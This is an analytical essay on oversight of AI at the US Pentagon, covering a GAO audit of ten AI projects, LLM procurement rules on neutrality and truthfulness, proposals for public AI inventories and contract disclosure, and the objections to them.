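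For the October 2026 report, GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. In four cases, the respondents said none of the project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026). Three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. The projects include weapons that recognise targets or see through camouflage (Eisner, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

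Ten projects are too few to say what share of the 378 have the same problem, and most may not be generative. A project can also have sound safety requirements even if nobody wrote them with the tenets in mind. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, since it came from people the department had put forward to answer questions about the project.

The central office was in a weak position to help them because most of its posts were empty and its Responsible AI council had not met for months. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the same audit on a little-known site, reports that officials from four parts of the department had problems during the lapse that "would have benefited from collaboration". The Air Force, for example, struggled to learn what others were doing while it set up its own oversight. The department has also been slow to identify its AI workforce.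 It told GAO in August 2024 that it would code the relevant jobs by September 2026, and that it needed more money to finish.

Auditors can get access and the CDAO has a list, so the evidence doesn't show that nobody can see the projects. But the people responsible for oversight are few, their number is uncertain, and they don't always know how individual projects work.

### What buying rules ask of vendors

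The newest rules for buying LLMs are about political neutrality and truthfulness. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October 2026 from John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, that puts into practice President Trump's 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under the order, LLMs that agencies buy must answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty, and not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

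Tenaglia's memo comes with three templates. The office that needs the model uses the first to record how much information it will demand. The second gives solicitation wording that tells vendors which documents to submit, and the third gives contract wording. Offices must comply with the order, but they can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase. The guidance also acknowledges that a reseller may know less about a model than its developer does.

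The table compares these demands with those on other subjects.

| Subject | What the rules ask for | How binding |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness and neutrality | Vendor documents, with ready-made bid and contract wording | Mandatory, with adaptable wording |
| Testing | Contract terms on testing; trials before award; test data the vendor cannot see | OMB directs agencies to include the terms and encourages early trials |
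| Limits on use | Models without company rules that restrict lawful military uses | Pentagon strategy, January 2026 |
| Legal review | Review by lawyers before fielding | Weapons |

GAO measured the department against OMB's April 2025 memo on buying AI, which is the source of the testing row. Vendor documents are a weaker check than tests on data the model has never seen, because a model maker can describe in detail how it trained a model to be accurate without showing that the model summarises intelligence reports accurately.

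The Pentagon has been much quicker to write standard contract clauses for neutrality than for testing. Its 2022 plan for Responsible AI called for a toolkit with standard clauses on testing, performance monitoring and data rights. The toolkit was still under development in September 2025, more than three years later. The neutrality templates came out about 15 months after the president's order. A presidential order gets more attention than an internal plan, but the comparison also shows that the department can produce standard AI clauses when its leaders want them.

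The buying policy conflicts with the companies' own safety restrictions. According to GAO, the January 2026 strategy makes objectivity a primary criterion for buying a model and, as part of Responsible AI, calls for choosing models whose makers put no limits on lawful military work. There is a reasonable case for rejecting such limits, since elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how armed forces operate. But doing so removes one outside check and leaves more work to the department's own testers and lawyers, at a time when the independent testing office has lost most of its staff.

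The "truth-seeking" requirement could still improve oversight if offices use it to request test results on whether a model admits when its information is incomplete. A model that does so is more useful to an intelligence analyst than one that guesses, but the records now almost never include such results.

The guidance also gives researchers a new search term, "Unbiased AI Principles". The order applies specifically to LLMs, so a solicitation that cites the principles is probably for a language model or a product that contains one, which makes the phrase a better marker than "artificial intelligence". A search for it will still miss solicitations from offices that reword the template and orders under older contracts that lack the clause. Researchers could also request the completed templates in which offices explain how much information they wanted, and check whether offices that buy models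 for operations ask for more than those that buy writing aids.

### Proposals for more disclosure

A defence AI inventory would be the largest change. OMB's rules for civilian agencies deal with most of the secrecy problem. An agency may withhold a use that the law lets it keep secret, but it should leave out only the details that need protection. It may not withhold a use to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. The Pentagon could publish its office uses in full and report the rest only as totals, which OMB already requires for waivers.

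An inventory's quality would depend on the staff who compile it. In December 2023, GAO made recommendations to 19 civilian agencies about their AI requirements, including some on keeping inventories up to date. The Pentagon would start with a list that looks too short. Even so, a published list would let outsiders point out what is missing, which they can't do with a classified one.

The government could also publish its AI agreements with the sensitive parts removed. The Intercept had to sue to get the 2025 agreements, and still faced a dispute about which version was final. Routinely publishing the signed texts would prevent that. It would also settle simple questions, such as whether a contract has any oversight terms, although a redaction like the one in OpenAI's agreement would hide the content of those terms.

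The public record contains no request to test any LLM used in targeting, and publishing more contracts would not produce the missing tests. Independent evaluators could test a model on data the vendor has never seen, report in full to officials and Congress, and release a short public summary.

Requiring notice to Congress is the easiest change to defend, because the defence committees already handle classified information. Lawmakers could extend the duties they have imposed for autonomous weapons, for example by requiring the department to notify them when it first uses a language model to help choose targets. That would do little for the public, but it would address the more serious of the two claims.

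### The objections

The objection about rivals has some force. Atkinson and O'Bryan recall that in 1954, the economist Armen Alchian worked out from share prices that lithium was the fusion fuel in the new hydrogen bomb. American analysts learn about the Chinese military from its tenders, and Chinese analysts could do the same with a Pentagon inventory. Atkinson and O'Bryan also warn that evidence of adoption can feed a race if rivals take it as a sign that the other side is speeding up.

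How much rivals would gain from disclosure depends on the detail. Naming the model in a targeting system, along with the unit and the task, could help an enemy attack or deceive it, but a list of offices that use a chatbot to draft personnel forms would help very little. The Pentagon already announces a good deal, including its user counts and the names of eight companies on its classified networks. Much of what it withholds is contract terms. Some of these may be sensitive, such as how to shut a system down, but a rival would gain little from knowing that a contract requires independent testing.

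Companies have a fair claim to protect their methods and prices, since competitors also read contracts. But auditors can publish useful cost figures without exposing a firm. GAO's April report describes an unnamed vendor's proposal to charge the Army about $300,000 per vehicle per year for AI software in its planned XM-30 combat vehicle, or more than $500 million a year in all. The Army rejected the proposal.

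Officials also argue that reporting slows buying. In its *Fact Sheet* (2025) on federal AI use, the White House promised to remove "burdensome agency reporting requirements". Veterans Affairs officials told GAO that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award, by which time the technology is no longer new. Bowne's study of AI firms gives the argument some independent support. It found that the firms see the Pentagon as an attractive customer but consider its contract rules among the biggest obstacles to working with it.

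This argument is strongest against duties that come before an award, such as long bid documents or extra approvals. Publishing an inventory entry or a redacted contract would take staff time, but it happens after the award and so can't delay the purchase. OMB has already reduced that work for civilian agencies, which can report common uses such as drafting documents or summarising reports once for the whole agency. The neutrality guidance adds paperwork before the award to every LLM purchase it covers, so the administration evidently accepts some delay when it cares about the result. The disagreement is therefore partly about which results justify a delay.
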